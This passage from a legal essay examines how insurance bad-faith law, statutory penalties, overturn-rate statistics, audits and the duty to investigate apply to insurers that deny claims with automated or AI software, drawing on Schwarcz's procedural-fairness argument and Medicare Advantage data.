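Several states already have parts of a system that scales remedies to fault. In 2008, Colorado added a statutory remedy to the bad-faith tort that its highest court had defined in *Savio*. Under sections 10-3-1115 and 10-3-1116 of its statutes, a policyholder whose insurer delays or denies a covered benefit without a reasonable basis can recover twice the benefit, plus legal fees and court costs. She does not have to prove knowledge or recklessness, as she would in tort, and she can still bring a tort claim.

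Texas's prompt-payment law applies regardless of fault. An insurer that turns out to owe a claim and has missed the statutory deadlines must pay 18 percent annual interest and reasonable legal fees, even if its refusal was reasonable and made in good faith. Since 2017, a lower, market-based interest rate has applied to property claims for damage by storms and other forces of nature.

For a vexatious refusal, an Illinois judge may award legal fees plus a sum "not to exceed any one of" three figures. In 1992 these were 25 percent of the recovery, $25,000, and the difference between the recovery and the insurer's best offer. The legislature has since raised the first two to 60 percent and $60,000.

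Suppose the burst pipe did $10,000 of damage. The insurer refuses the claim and offers nothing. The homeowner loses $3,000 in rent, spends $8,000 on a lawyer and wins a year later. The table shows what she would get on top of the $10,000. It includes one year of interest where a statute provides it, but not the ordinary interest that courts may add to any judgment.

| | Understandable mistake | Careless but sincere | Knew the claim was good |
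|---|---|---|---|
| Model statute of 1992 | $9,200 | $9,200, or $12,200 if facts it was aware of should have warned it | $12,200, plus up to $250,000 for an evil motive or a general practice |
| Colorado | Nothing | $28,000 | $28,000, plus tort damages for rent and distress and perhaps punitive damages |
| Texas | $9,800 | $12,800 or more, if it should have known the claim was clearly good | $12,800 or more, perhaps with punitive damages |
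| Illinois | Nothing | Up to $14,000, if the judge finds the refusal vexatious | Up to $14,000 |

The Texas figures for a careless or dishonest insurer include the lost rent, which she would recover through the tort. The Illinois figure assumes that the lowest of the three limits binds the judge, for a total of $6,000 plus the legal fees. If the judge could choose among the limits, the maximum would be $68,000. The phrase "any one of" does not make clear which reading is right.

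Legal fees make up most of what the homeowner gets in the first column. Without them, she would keep $2,000 of a $10,000 claim after paying an $8,000 lawyer's bill. In Colorado and Illinois, she doesn't recover those fees if the insurer's mistake was reasonable, which is a strong reason for Henderson's first two steps.

Colorado's statute punishes carelessness far more heavily than he wanted. Its penalty also grows with the claim, whatever the delay cost the policyholder. An insurer that unreasonably delayed paying a $500,000 house fire claim could owe a $1 million penalty even if the delay did the policyholder little harm, so Schwartz and Appel's complaint about proportion has some force in such cases. A legislature could keep the lower standard of fault but replace the multiple of the claim with the policyholder's actual economic loss, up to some limit.

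Charging interest on late payments regardless of fault also gives insurers a reason to replace adjusters with a more accurate system. In the earlier example, the adjusters wrongly refused 10,800 claims a year and the learned system 2,700, yet the system exposed the insurer to far larger damages. If each of those claims was worth $10,000 and the insurer paid every one a year late with 18 percent interest, it would owe $19.4 million in interest for the adjusters' mistakes and $4.9 million for the system's. This incentive works only if the mistakes are discovered, because the insurer owes no interest on a valid claim that the policyholder has given up on.

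## The case for judging the fairness of the process

Suppose the program correctly refused the homeowner's claim. A plumber later confirms that the pipe leaked slowly, and her policy doesn't cover slow leaks. In most states she has no bad faith claim, whichever standard of fault the courts apply.

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the insurer may still have wronged her. He argues that refusing a claim without meaningful human review, an adequate explanation or a real chance to be heard is an injury in itself, even if the refusal is correct. His July 2026 draft essay honours the insurance scholar Kenneth Abraham, whose 1986 book *Distributing Risk* explained bad faith law as a remedy for the insurer's one-sided gamble. On Abraham's account, a careless investigation matters because it may cost the policyholder money or delay payment. Schwarcz accepts this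 but thinks a fair process is also part of what she paid for.

### What an automated refusal takes away

The argument relies on research into procedural justice, which studies how people judge whether others make decisions about them fairly. Its central figure, Tom Tyler, found that people's acceptance of legal authority depends heavily on whether they think the procedure was fair, not only on whether they won. Researchers have since found the same effect in workplaces, schools, families and encounters with the police. People look for a chance to state their case (voice), respectful treatment (dignity), neutrality, and a decision-maker whose motives they can trust.

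Psychologists first thought that people like fair procedures because such procedures tend to reach the right answer. The dominant explanation now is that people take the way an authority treats them as a sign of their standing in a group. If people want a hearing only as protection against mistakes, accurate enough software removes the need for one. But if they want it as a sign of their standing, even software that makes no errors will not satisfy them.

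Schwarcz describes three injuries. The homeowner loses dignity because she is judged "without being seen". She loses her voice because she uploads photographs to a portal instead of being heard by someone who can respond. And the insurer damages their relationship because it sold her a promise of help and answers with an automated process when she needs it. He cites studies of psychiatric patients facing involuntary commitment, who felt less coerced when staff listened to them and respected them, whatever the outcome. Secrecy worsens all three injuries because the homeowner usually cannot tell whether a person looked at her claim.

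Human adjusters do not always do better than software. Gruenberg dealt with people throughout, and one of them allegedly hinted that he was an arsonist. Schwarcz concedes that many policyholders expect little neutrality from adjusters, but says a person can at least listen and explain, and that insurers routinely tell their staff to do so. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which is about government agencies, argues by contrast that a form letter is often the only explanation a refused claimant gets, and that AI could write an individual one cheaply. Software should be compared with the human process it replaces, which at some insurers may never have included much of a hearing.

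### Do people object to the machine or to its mistakes?

An experiment on hiring separates the two explanations better than most. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices, each between two imaginary screening systems. The researchers randomly varied who made the decision, whether applicants could appeal to a person, the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected (10, 20 or 30 percent), and three other features.

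A right of appeal made people about 16 percentage points more likely to choose a system, and this hardly changed with the error rate. If people valued an appeal only as a way to correct errors, it should have attracted them more when errors were common. Having a person make the final decision added about 27 points, nearly as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30 percent to 10. This effect did not rise with the error rate either, though it varied too much to pass the test of steadiness that the appeal effect passed.

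This supports Schwarcz, up to a point. The job seekers were choosing between descriptions, and nobody had rejected them. Every system also made a fair number of mistakes, so the experiment cannot show how people would feel about one that made almost none. It also left out price, which matters in insurance because customers pay for human review through their premiums.

People might also get used to machines. Schwarcz raises this objection in a footnote, noting that many people now turn to chatbots for emotional support and say they feel understood. He replies that someone who consults a chatbot keeps control of her own life, whereas an insurer that refuses a claim exercises power over the claimant. That explains why the claimant needs a fair process more than the chatbot user does, but not why only a person could provide one.

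The evidence on habituation is thin and rather old. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed about 1,500 Swiss adults in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and a similar number in the summer of 2023, after it. The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" in the decisions described rose from 23 to 30 percent, and support for leaving decisions entirely to people rose from 18 to 26 percent. So objections at first rose with exposure. But the second survey came only about nine months after the release, and opinion could have moved either way since.

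How fair an automated process seems can also depend on the kind of decision. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes an American experiment from 2018 in which people thought algorithms and human managers about equally fair at tasks such as scheduling, but thought algorithms less fair at hiring and judging work. Insurance claims involve both kinds of decision. Refusing a fourth day of car hire under a policy that pays for three is close to scheduling, while deciding whether a patient needs another week of rehabilitation is much closer to judging a person. The injury Schwarcz describes is probably slight in the first case and serious in the second. He would leave courts to draw such distinctions as cases arise.

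### Two routes into bad faith law

Courts already distinguish substantive bad faith, which is an unreasonable coverage decision, from procedural bad faith, which is an unreasonable way of reaching or communicating a coverage decision. Schwarcz offers courts two ways to apply procedural bad faith to automated denials, and expects the choice between them to vary with each state's existing law.

An independent claim would let the policyholder sue over an automated refusal without showing that the insurer owed her anything. Under a separate inference, a court would treat automation without meaningful oversight as prima facie evidence of recklessness, which means evidence sufficient to prove it unless the insurer rebuts it.

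The inference would help the Milwaukee homeowner whose pipe really had burst. Once she showed that nobody had reviewed her claim, the insurer would have to explain why it trusted the program, presumably by producing its test results. That seems sensible, since only the insurer has those results. The inference is less convincing as a description of the insurer's state of mind, because a company that has tested its program thoroughly is not ignoring a risk merely by having no person review the program's decisions.

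The inference does not help the homeowner whose leak was slow, because she would still have to show that the insurer had no reasonable basis for refusing, and it had one. Only the independent claim gives effect to Schwarcz's central idea that a refusal can wrong the policyholder even when it is correct.

### Where a correct refusal defeats the suit

Few states allow an independent claim. Schwarcz says most require at least a wrong decision on coverage, and he cites the Eleventh Circuit's *Walker v. Life Insurance Company of North America* (2023), a federal appeal decided under Alabama law. In that case, even a wrong decision was not enough. Cherri Walker, a respiratory therapist, stopped work in 2012 because of fibromyalgia, arthritis and chronic pain. Her insurer paid disability benefits for two years, then refused to continue them under the policy's stricter test for longer absences. A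 jury found that the insurer had broken the contract and awarded her $160,342. Her bad faith claim never reached the jury because two doctors and a rehabilitation specialist had reported that she could work, which gave the insurer an arguable reason to refuse. Under *Brechbill*, that reason also defeated her complaint about the investigation.

But Walker hardly suffered the injury Schwarcz describes. Several people studied her records, and one of the reviewing doctors called her physicians. She complained that the reviewers reached the wrong answer.

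In the Iowa Supreme Court's *Bellville v. Farm Bureau Mutual Insurance Co* (2005), the policyholder also won on the contract but lost on bad faith. Roger Bellville's wife died when his motorcycle hit a turning car. The other driver had only $50,000 of coverage, so Bellville claimed under his own policy, which paid up to $300,000. Farm Bureau blamed him for 30 percent of the accident and refused his demand for $270,000. One jury awarded him the full $300,000, and another awarded punitive damages for bad faith. The court overturned the bad faith verdict, partly because a police report had blamed him. A poor investigation can help show that an insurer should have known its refusal was groundless, but it is not enough "standing alone."

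Section 20A reaches much the same result by requiring harm. Comment h excuses an insurer that skimps on investigation under "a cynical policy to reduce administrative costs" if the insurance policy did not cover the loss. A policyholder's lawyer might describe automated denials in those words.

In the comment's first illustration, Lana's house burns in mildly suspicious circumstances. Her insurer, which has recently decided to pursue fraud aggressively, looks only for evidence against her. It finds enough to raise a genuine doubt and refuses the claim, but she eventually overcomes the refusal. The American Law Institute says the insurer is not liable for bad faith, because a fair investigation would have found the same evidence and led to the same first decision.

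Comment h also allows liability for "other harm" caused by deficient claims processing, and Schwarcz could argue that denying a claim without hearing the policyholder is such a harm. The illustration makes that argument difficult. Most people would be distressed to find their own insurer trying to prove they committed arson, yet the drafters conclude that the investigation did Lana no harm. Under comment j she could still sue separately for intentional infliction of emotional distress, but only for extreme and outrageous conduct that causes severe emotional harm, and a polite automated denial letter would not qualify.

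### Washington and Arizona

The main exception is the Washington Supreme Court's *Coventry Assocs. v. Am. States Ins* (1998). Heavy rain sent mud into a retaining wall at an apartment site, and the wall collapsed. The insurer's adjuster read two of the policy's six forms, looked only at the damage to the wall, and refused the claim. The policy excluded landslides caused by rain, so the builder lost on coverage. For the purposes of the appeal, the insurer conceded that it had investigated in bad faith, but argued that nobody pays a premium for an investigation. The court held that the duty of good faith is separate from the duty to pay, and that a premium also buys some peace of mind that the insurer will deal fairly with a claim.

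The remedy was modest. The builder had to prove actual harm, and it could not recover the policy benefit or part of its premium. It could claim what the bad investigation had cost it, such as the fees of engineers it hired to do the insurer's work, plus general tort damages. In *St. Paul Fire and Marine Ins. Co. v. Onvia, Inc* (2008), the Washington Supreme Court extended the rule to a liability insurer that had allegedly ignored notice of a lawsuit for months, and again required proof of harm. The law firm Bullivant predicted in *liability insureds may sue for bad faith* that damages in such cases would be minimal, though people, unlike companies, might recover for distress.

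A Seattle homeowner with a slow leak might therefore recover her plumber's bill, and perhaps some compensation for distress, if she could show that denying her claim without an inspection was unreasonable and not just an honest mistake. Washington adopted this rule in a case about a human adjuster, so it needs no special provision for software.

Arizona allows a similar claim but requires more fault. In a 1992 case, *Deese v. State Farm*, a jury found that the insurer had not broken the contract but still awarded damages for bad faith, and the state's highest court approved. Under a later Arizona ruling quoted in PropertyCasualty360's *Defenses to the Tort of Bad Faith* (2015), an insurer can be liable even if the claim was fairly debatable. Jurors may consider how the insurer investigated, evaluated and processed the claim, but they must find that it acted unreasonably and knew it. So a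 state can accept Schwarcz's view of what courts should judge and still side with insurers on how much fault to require.

Schwarcz also cites *Rosales-Mireles v. United States* (2018), in which the US Supreme Court held that an error in calculating the recommended range for a prison sentence ordinarily deserves correction, even if the judge might impose the same sentence again. He takes this to show that the law can remedy a flawed process without proof that it changed the outcome. The analogy is weaker than it seems, because the prisoner had already shown a reasonable probability that the error affected his sentence, and his remedy was a new hearing rather than money.

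### Markets, cost and class actions

One objection to Schwarcz's proposal is that customers who dislike automated refusals can choose another insurer, while others may prefer the lower premium. He answers that buyers know very little about how insurers handle claims, and that one insurer's automated refusals can damage trust in all insurers. He also notes that no insurer seems to advertise cheaper cover in return for fully automated decisions. This is weak evidence, since insurers are unlikely to advertise how they refuse claims.

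A sympathetic response on the blog Property Insurance Coverage Law, which is written for policyholders and the adjusters they hire, calls for disclosure and urges policyholders to ask whether software assessed their photographs, changed the estimate, scored the claim for fraud or summarised the file, and whether the adjuster had real authority to disagree. If insurers routinely answered these questions, procedural bad faith would be much easier to prove, though the answers would come too late to help anyone choose an insurer.

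Schwarcz concedes that his rule could raise premiums and that human reviewers sometimes make a program's decisions less accurate. He thinks fairer treatment and greater public trust may justify these drawbacks, which insurers could limit by automating full payments and leaving refusals to human reviewers. He cites Lemonade as an example, though its bot can also refuse claims.

He also concedes that it is hard to tell real review from a rubber stamp, and that more of these disputes would need long discovery or even a trial. He suggests that courts could begin with reviewers who plainly had no time, information, authority or incentive to disagree.

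Class actions are the most serious difficulty, because everyone affected would have to prove the same thing, that the insurer sent a whole category of claims through a program without real review. Suppose the learned system in the earlier example, which wrongly refused 2,700 claims a year, refused 54,000 a year in all. Under an independent claim, all 54,000 policyholders might sue together. At $1,000 each, the insurer would owe $54 million, 95 percent of it to people whose claims it had been right to refuse. Requiring proof of harm, as Washington does, would reduce that sum. Policyholders who spent nothing and suffered no distress would recover nothing, and the others' losses would differ so much that a single suit would be harder to bring.

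## When an insurer can be said to know that its model is wrong

The choice between negligence and intent matters most when a policyholder has to prove what the insurer knew. Even if nobody at the company read the Milwaukee homeowner's claim before a program refused it, an engineer there may have known that the program mistook most pipes that burst behind a wall for slow leaks. Her best evidence may therefore concern thousands of other people's claims, and the court has to decide what that evidence proves about hers.

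### Whose knowledge counts

Under comment d of section 20A, it is enough that one employee or agent knew. The American Law Institute does not say that this person must be senior or have handled the claim. It leaves open whether a court may combine what several people knew. Suppose the engineer knows about the hidden pipes but assumes that an adjuster checks every refusal, while the claims director knows that nobody checks but thinks the program is accurate. Neither knows that the company is refusing valid claims unexamined. Whether a court may combine their knowledge could decide the case under the stricter standard, but it hardly matters under a negligence standard, because a reasonable insurer would have made sure the two talked to each other.

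The people who designed the program usually know most about its errors, because they tested it, and they also know what they built it to do. *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Cohen Ziffer, advises policyholders to ask for the training data, since software that optimises payouts may support a bad faith claim. A program that predicts what a repair will cost might produce the same figure on many files as one that predicts the least a customer will accept, but a court can ask whoever chose which one to build for their reasons.

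Managers may never see a test result, yet they decide how freely staff can disagree with the program. In July 2026 two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare that the subcommittee had documented ways in which insurers' employees may have felt pressure to follow machine recommendations. A manager who penalises disagreement deprives the company of one of its easiest ways to learn about the program's errors. If staff then rarely overrule the program, that is weak evidence that it is accurate.

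It is harder to say when a supplier's knowledge counts as the insurer's. Comment o makes an insurer liable for the bad faith of outside firms it hires to process claims, and the American Law Institute's researchers found no decision to the contrary. NaviHealth, the UnitedHealth business behind nH Predict, is a fairly clear example of such a firm. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) found in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) that naviHealth processed half of all requests for skilled nursing facility admission at the 19 insurers reviewed.

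A company that only sells a program to an insurer, which runs it itself, is not obviously processing claims. The homeowner could argue that the company is processing claims if the program denies them on its own. If she loses that argument, the law may treat an insurer that buys its software as knowing less than one that builds it. Few health insurers build all of their software.

*The Accountability Baseline*, a newsletter from a firm that represents insurers, advises them to make suppliers provide documentation of how their tools work (Jacobs, 2026). An insurer that never asked for error rates has been careless. Whether it has also been reckless probably depends on whether it had some reason to expect them to be high.

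Employees who handle appeals read the files, and when they reverse a refusal, they have usually concluded that the company should pay. A reversal comes too late to show what the insurer knew when it refused that claim, but it can help show what the insurer knew when it decided the next one, especially if both came from the same patient. Sharon Merkley says that Humana kept refusing her the same care after she had won her appeals. If that is true, nobody needs statistics about the model to show what Humana knew, because by the second refusal it had information about her in particular. Humana could answer that patients recover, so winning an appeal one week does not settle whether the care is still necessary the next. The senators asked UnitedHealthcare how many patients it had refused again after they won an appeal over the same or similar care.

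### When indifference is enough

Under *Anderson*, a plumber's report that nobody opened could be enough for a jury to infer knowledge. The homeowner who sent only photographs has a harder case, because the insurer ignored facts about its program, not about her pipe. The Wisconsin Supreme Court wrote of indifference "to facts or to proofs", and "facts" is broad enough to include facts about the program, but a court would have to extend the rule to cover her case.

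It would also have to decide how much the insurer must have known. Every insurer knows that some of its refusals are wrong. In the earlier example, the learned system wrongly refused 2,700 claims out of 54,000 refusals, or 5 percent. Knowing that figure can hardly make an insurer reckless about every refusal, because adjusters make mistakes too, and no insurer could then safely employ them. But suppose that all 2,700 mistakes were among 4,500 refusals involving pipes behind walls. An insurer that knows this knows that any refusal in that group is more likely wrong than right, and it is hard to see how it could honestly keep sending them out.

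The two standards differ most when the chance of error is lower. Assume that a plumber's visit costs $200 and that a wrongful refusal costs the homeowner $10,000. Comment k of section 20A requires an insurer to give its customer's interests equal weight with its own, so a visit is worthwhile whenever the chance of error exceeds 2 percent. An insurer that knew the chance was 10 percent and sent nobody would probably be negligent. Few juries would call it reckless on that figure alone, although one could, because the American Law Institute gives no numerical threshold.

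In Alabama, the homeowner could argue instead that the insurer intentionally failed to find out whether it had a lawful reason to refuse the claim. The insurer will reply that it found out by running the program. That is a fair answer if it had tested the program and found it reliable, but if it had no idea how often the program was right, the answer is not much better than saying it drew lots. A manager who cancels a planned audit to avoid seeing the results has intentionally failed to find out, but a company where nobody thought of an audit has not. That company might still escape liability, although Alabama juries, like Wisconsin's, can also infer knowledge from reckless indifference.

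### What a high overturn rate proves

Plaintiffs, including the patients suing UnitedHealth, often rely on appeals to show that an insurer must have known its model was wrong. But the overturn rate covers only the denials that somebody appealed, so a 90 percent rate does not show that 90 percent of all denials were wrong.

Let *a* be the share of denials that patients or their doctors appeal and *r* the share of those appeals that succeed. The insurer has then reversed *a* × *r* of all its denials. The appeals figures don't show how the other 1 − *a* would have fared on appeal. The share of all denials that would be reversed on appeal is therefore between *a* × *r*, if none of the unappealed denials would have been reversed, and *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*), if all of them would have been.

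The best public figures on denials and appeals come from Medicare Advantage. Home and car insurers publish nothing comparable, though Medicare Advantage members generally cannot bring a state bad faith claim. An American Hospital Association news item (2025) gives the 2023 totals from KFF, a health policy research organisation. Insurers denied 3.2 million prior authorization requests that year, patients and doctors appealed 11.7 percent of the denials, and 81.7 percent of the appeals succeeded at least in part. For 2024, KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports 4.1 million denials and almost the same rates of appeal and reversal. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarises the inspector general's figures for three kinds of care after a hospital stay.

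| Denials | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Share of all denials that would be reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2023 | 11.7% | 81.7% | 10% to 98% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
| Skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% |
| Long-term care hospitals, June 2024 | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% |
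| Plaintiffs' allegations against UnitedHealth | 0.2% | 90% | 0.2% to almost 100% |

The width of each range is the share of denials that nobody appealed, regardless of the overturn rate. According to the senators' letter, UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7 percent of appealed denials of admission to skilled nursing facilities, but that figure does not show what would have happened if the other patients had appealed. The range in the last row rules out almost nothing because, according to the plaintiffs, only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal.

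The bottom of the range is more useful because insurers knew it without estimating anything. In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly reversed about 380,000 of their own denials. At least 17 percent of denials for skilled nursing care were overturned on review.

Appealed denials are an unreliable guide to the others because patients don't appeal at random. People with strong cases or doctors willing to help have more reason to appeal, which suggests that the other denials were more often correct. But a confused patient who has just left hospital may have an excellent case and nobody to pursue it. Comparing two insurers' overturn rates can also mislead, because appeal rates differ a great deal between insurers. KFF found that patients appealed 1.6 percent of denials at Kaiser and 19.9 percent at CVS.

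A reversal does not always mean that the first decision was unreasonable. The doctor may have left out a record and sent it with the appeal, in which case the insurer could have been right both times. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that AHIP, the insurers' trade association, made this point about the inspector general's 2026 findings. KFF offers another explanation for reversals. If the insurer upholds its denial, the case goes to an outside reviewer, and losing there lowers the plan's published quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals may find it cheaper to reverse the denials that are appealed.

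These explanations probably account for some reversals, but an insurer that gives way to protect its rating is paying people who complain and keeping the money of people who do not. Missing records do not explain very well why overturn rates ranged from 51 percent at Kaiser to 95.5 percent at Centene, unless doctors who deal with Centene submit incomplete records much more often. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, only about 29 percent of first appeals over prior authorization succeeded in 2022, though traditional Medicare requires authorization for far fewer services.

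An insurer could learn much about whether its model is wrong by recording why it reversed each denial. The first decision needs explaining if staff reached a different answer from the same file, but may not if they relied on new evidence such as an X-ray. Outsiders rarely see these reasons, which is partly why plaintiffs ask for documents about appeals.

### What an audit adds

A random audit does not depend on who chooses to appeal. The auditor reviews a random sample of all refusals, including those that nobody contested.

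The HHS inspector general's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) did this with denials from the first week of June 2019. The auditors sampled 250 prior authorization denials from 15 of the largest insurers, allowing for differences in size, and dropped three that did not qualify. Coding experts checked each denial against the coverage rules. Where the dispute was medical, a doctor read the records, and the auditors counted the care as necessary only if a panel of three doctors agreed that it was.

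Auditors who reviewed 247 files estimated that 13.3 percent of the denials had met Medicare's coverage rules and should have been approved. Because the sample was small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 8.9 to 19.3 percent. KFF's figures show that patients appealed 7.5 percent of denials in 2019 and won more than eight in ten appeals. By the formula above, between about 6 and 99 percent of all denials would be reversed on appeal. The audit and the formula measure slightly different things, because an insurer can reverse a denial that was correct on the original file, but the 247 files were still far more informative than a year of appeals.

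Treating the overturn rate as the error rate would have overstated the problem about sixfold. But the audit does not clear the insurers, because roughly four in five of the wrongful denials still stood after three months. Only 2.8 percent of all the denials were both wrong under the rules and reversed in that time.

The 13.3 percent figure should not be applied directly to today's models. It covers every kind of treatment, and denials of nursing care may well be wrong more often. UnitedHealth also began using nH Predict only the following month. The figure doesn't measure bad faith either, because a refusal can be wrong and still fairly debatable. A common cause of the mistaken denials was insurers' use of their own clinical criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. The inspector general thought the official guidance was too vague to tell whether insurers could use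 such criteria. An audit meant to test for bad faith would also have to ask reviewers whether a reasonable insurer could have refused.

A home insurer could run a similar audit for $80,000 by drawing 400 of the 54,000 refusals in the example and sending a plumber to each house at $200 a visit. It should find about 20 mistakes, which would put the overall error rate somewhere between 3 and 8 percent. More importantly, all 20 would be among the roughly 33 sampled refusals that involve pipes behind walls, so the insurer would know which refusals not to trust. Inspecting all 4,500 refusals of that kind would cost $900,000, compared with $10.8 million for all 54,000.

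An insurer that acts on the audit's result can also use the audit in its defense under either standard, but if it ignores the result, the homeowner's lawyer can use the audit to prove her case. Under comment g, an insurer may not defend a denial with facts it learned only afterwards. If courts apply that rule to facts about software, an insurer that first tested its program after a customer sued could not use good results to show that it had a reasonable basis when it denied the claim.

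### Which warnings could show recklessness

The strongest evidence that an insurer knows its model is wrong is probably an audit that identifies a kind of claim the model wrongly denies, or repeated refusals of a claim that the same customer has already won. After either, the insurer can no longer say that its mistakes were scattered and unpredictable.

Warnings from staff vary more. A large company receives many complaints about its software, and some of them are wrong, so a jury would want to know who received the warning, how specific it was and what the recipient did about it. Jacobs advises insurers to record every time an adjuster overrules the program, because those records show independent judgment. The same records can also contain warnings that the insurer failed to review, for example if adjusters keep overruling the program on hidden pipes and nobody tells the engineers.

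A high overturn rate is weaker evidence of error, for the reasons above, but a good reason to investigate. The inspector general found that insurers reversed 97 percent of the appealed nursing facility denials issued by naviHealth, and questioned whether insurers were training and supervising their contractors properly. An insurer that sees such a rate and samples the unappealed denials has acted responsibly, whatever it finds. If it sees that rate year after year and never checks the unappealed denials, it would have trouble showing that it cared whether they were correct.

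Comparisons with other companies work in the same way. UnitedHealthcare denied 66 percent of requests for inpatient rehabilitation in June 2024, while 16 smaller insurers denied 41 percent on average. The inspector general could not tell why some insurers' rates were so much higher. A company might have good reasons for a high rate, such as sicker or healthier members, but it ought to know what they are.

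A learned system can also become less accurate without anyone changing it, because the claims it receives no longer resemble the ones it learned from. Engineers call this drift. For example, a program trained on photographs of old copper pipes might do badly as more houses have plastic ones. The first sign is often a rise in refusals, which could equally come from a change in the weather or a burst of fraud. An insurer that ignores a rise lasting one month is at most careless, but the longer it ignores an unexplained rise, the closer it comes to recklessness.

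General warnings are the weakest evidence that an insurer knows its model is wrong. In their letter, the senators put UnitedHealthcare on notice that Congress doubted its denials, and asked what it had done since October 2025 to stop predictive technology from unduly influencing clinicians. After that, its executives cannot claim to be unaware of the issue. But the letter does not identify a fault in a particular program, and an insurer can know that software is sometimes wrong without knowing that its own is.

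### When the two standards agree

Suppose an insurer starts using its program in January after thorough tests that missed the problem with hidden pipes. If the program denies a valid claim that month, the homeowner recovers the cost of her repairs under either standard and probably nothing more. If the insurer had skipped the tests, she could also recover her lost rent in Honolulu, but probably not in Milwaukee.

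In June an employee who handles appeals reports that she has reversed 30 of 40 refusals involving pipes behind walls, all without new evidence. A reasonable insurer would now send those claims to a person. If this insurer carries on as before, it is disregarding a specific warning, so a homeowner whose claim it wrongly refuses in July should win in both cities.

The remaining question is whether the insurer owes anything to the people it refused between January and June. Under comment e, the duty lasts from the claim until its "final resolution". An insurer could argue that a refusal nobody appealed is final, so it owes those customers nothing for what it learned later. The homeowner would reply that a mistaken refusal does not resolve a claim. The Wisconsin Supreme Court case over Tower's uncorrected policy raised a similar question and may help her, though the claim in that case was still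 open.

The standards still give different results when an insurer never receives a warning. Some insurers receive none because their software works well. Others receive none because they don't record why appeals succeed, don't audit denials, and have staff who have learned not to question the program's decisions. To hold one of these insurers liable under the *Anderson* test, a court would have to find that it was reckless in how it arranged its work. That is possible if someone chose the arrangement to avoid learning about problems. If it developed without that purpose, the homeowner in Milwaukee would probably lose.

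## What a reasonable investigation requires when a model assesses the claim

An insurer must investigate each claim before denying it, even if it has received no warning about its program. The quality of the investigation matters under either standard of fault, because a denial without a proper investigation often has no reasonable basis. The duty is older than modern claims software, and the lawyers and regulators who wrote it had human adjusters in mind.

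### The duty to investigate

In comment i of section 20A, the American Law Institute expects an insurer to investigate whenever it has a question of fact or law to resolve. A reasonable insurer investigates promptly, hires independent experts when the facts require them, and looks for evidence both for and against the claim. It responds if the policyholder sends important new facts after a refusal. It also considers every clause that might cover the loss, even after finding one that does not.

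One of the Institute's illustrations resembles *Jordan v. Allstate*. Part of Laura's living room floor collapses, and her insurer reasonably applies an exclusion for rot but ignores a collapse clause that it knows might cover her. In the illustration, the insurer is subject to liability. That conclusion depends partly on what the insurer knew, so Laura would have a harder case if a program whose rules contained only the exclusions had denied her claim.

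State regulators enforce a similar duty through unfair claims practices rules based on NAIC's *Unfair Claims Settlement Practices Act* (1997), a model law also called Model 900. Its list of unfair practices includes "refusing to pay claims without conducting a reasonable investigation" and failing to adopt reasonable standards for investigating claims promptly. The second item applies well to software, because an insurer that installs a claims program has in effect adopted a standard. The law firm McGuireWoods quotes a longer version that requires an investigation "based upon all available information". Those words are missing from NAIC's current text but remain in some states' statutes, including Pennsylvania's. An insurer whose program read only two codes would have difficulty meeting that requirement.

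Policyholders cannot sue under the model act, and its fines are small. A regulator can fine an insurer up to $1,000 per violation and $100,000 in total, or $250,000 in total if the insurer consciously disregarded the act. In the earlier example, an insurer wrongly refused 2,700 claims a year, so the lower limit comes to about $37 per claim. Inspecting every refused claim for a pipe behind a wall would cost nine times the fine. Losing its licence is a greater threat to the insurer. The regulator can suspend or revoke the licence if the insurer "knew or reasonably should have known" that it was breaking the act, which is close to the Texas test for bad faith. Once a regulator has found a general practice of poor investigation, it can therefore impose the act's heaviest penalty for negligence, even in a state whose courts require more than negligence.

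### Codes, forecasts and whole files

Some refusals need no investigation. If a doctor bills twice for the same appointment, the billing codes contain all the relevant facts, and a program can compare them. But a mismatch between a diagnosis and a treatment may only mean that somebody mistyped a code, and Schwarcz points out that a patient's circumstances can make an unusual treatment appropriate. A mismatch is therefore a reason to review the patient's file, and an insurer that refuses the claim without doing so has not investigated it. If the doctor resubmits the same codes with a letter explaining them, the program will reach the same result because it compares only the codes.

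Even a perfect forecast based on similar patients cannot establish when a particular patient will be ready to leave a nursing home. Suppose a program correctly predicts that half of all patients like a certain woman with a broken hip will be ready to leave by day 17. The other half will still need care on day 18, so an insurer that stops paying for everyone on day 17 will be wrong about half of them. The forecast can reasonably prompt the insurer to check how she is doing, but it cannot replace that check. It may also omit what matters most. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* that health records often lack information about social support, such as whether a daughter can help her at home. If she catches an infection on day 12, the forecast will not reflect it until someone enters the new information and runs the program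 again.

Training a program on past cases can also undermine the duty to be even-handed, which comment k describes as acting as a "neutral decisionmaker". Mello and colleagues warn that a program trained on an insurer's earlier decisions learns to reproduce the insurer's refusals as if they were correct. If the company refused too much rehabilitation for ten years, its new program will probably do the same. Such a program also does not much resemble the independent expert of comment i, especially if the insurer owns the company that makes it, as UnitedHealth owns the maker of nH Predict.

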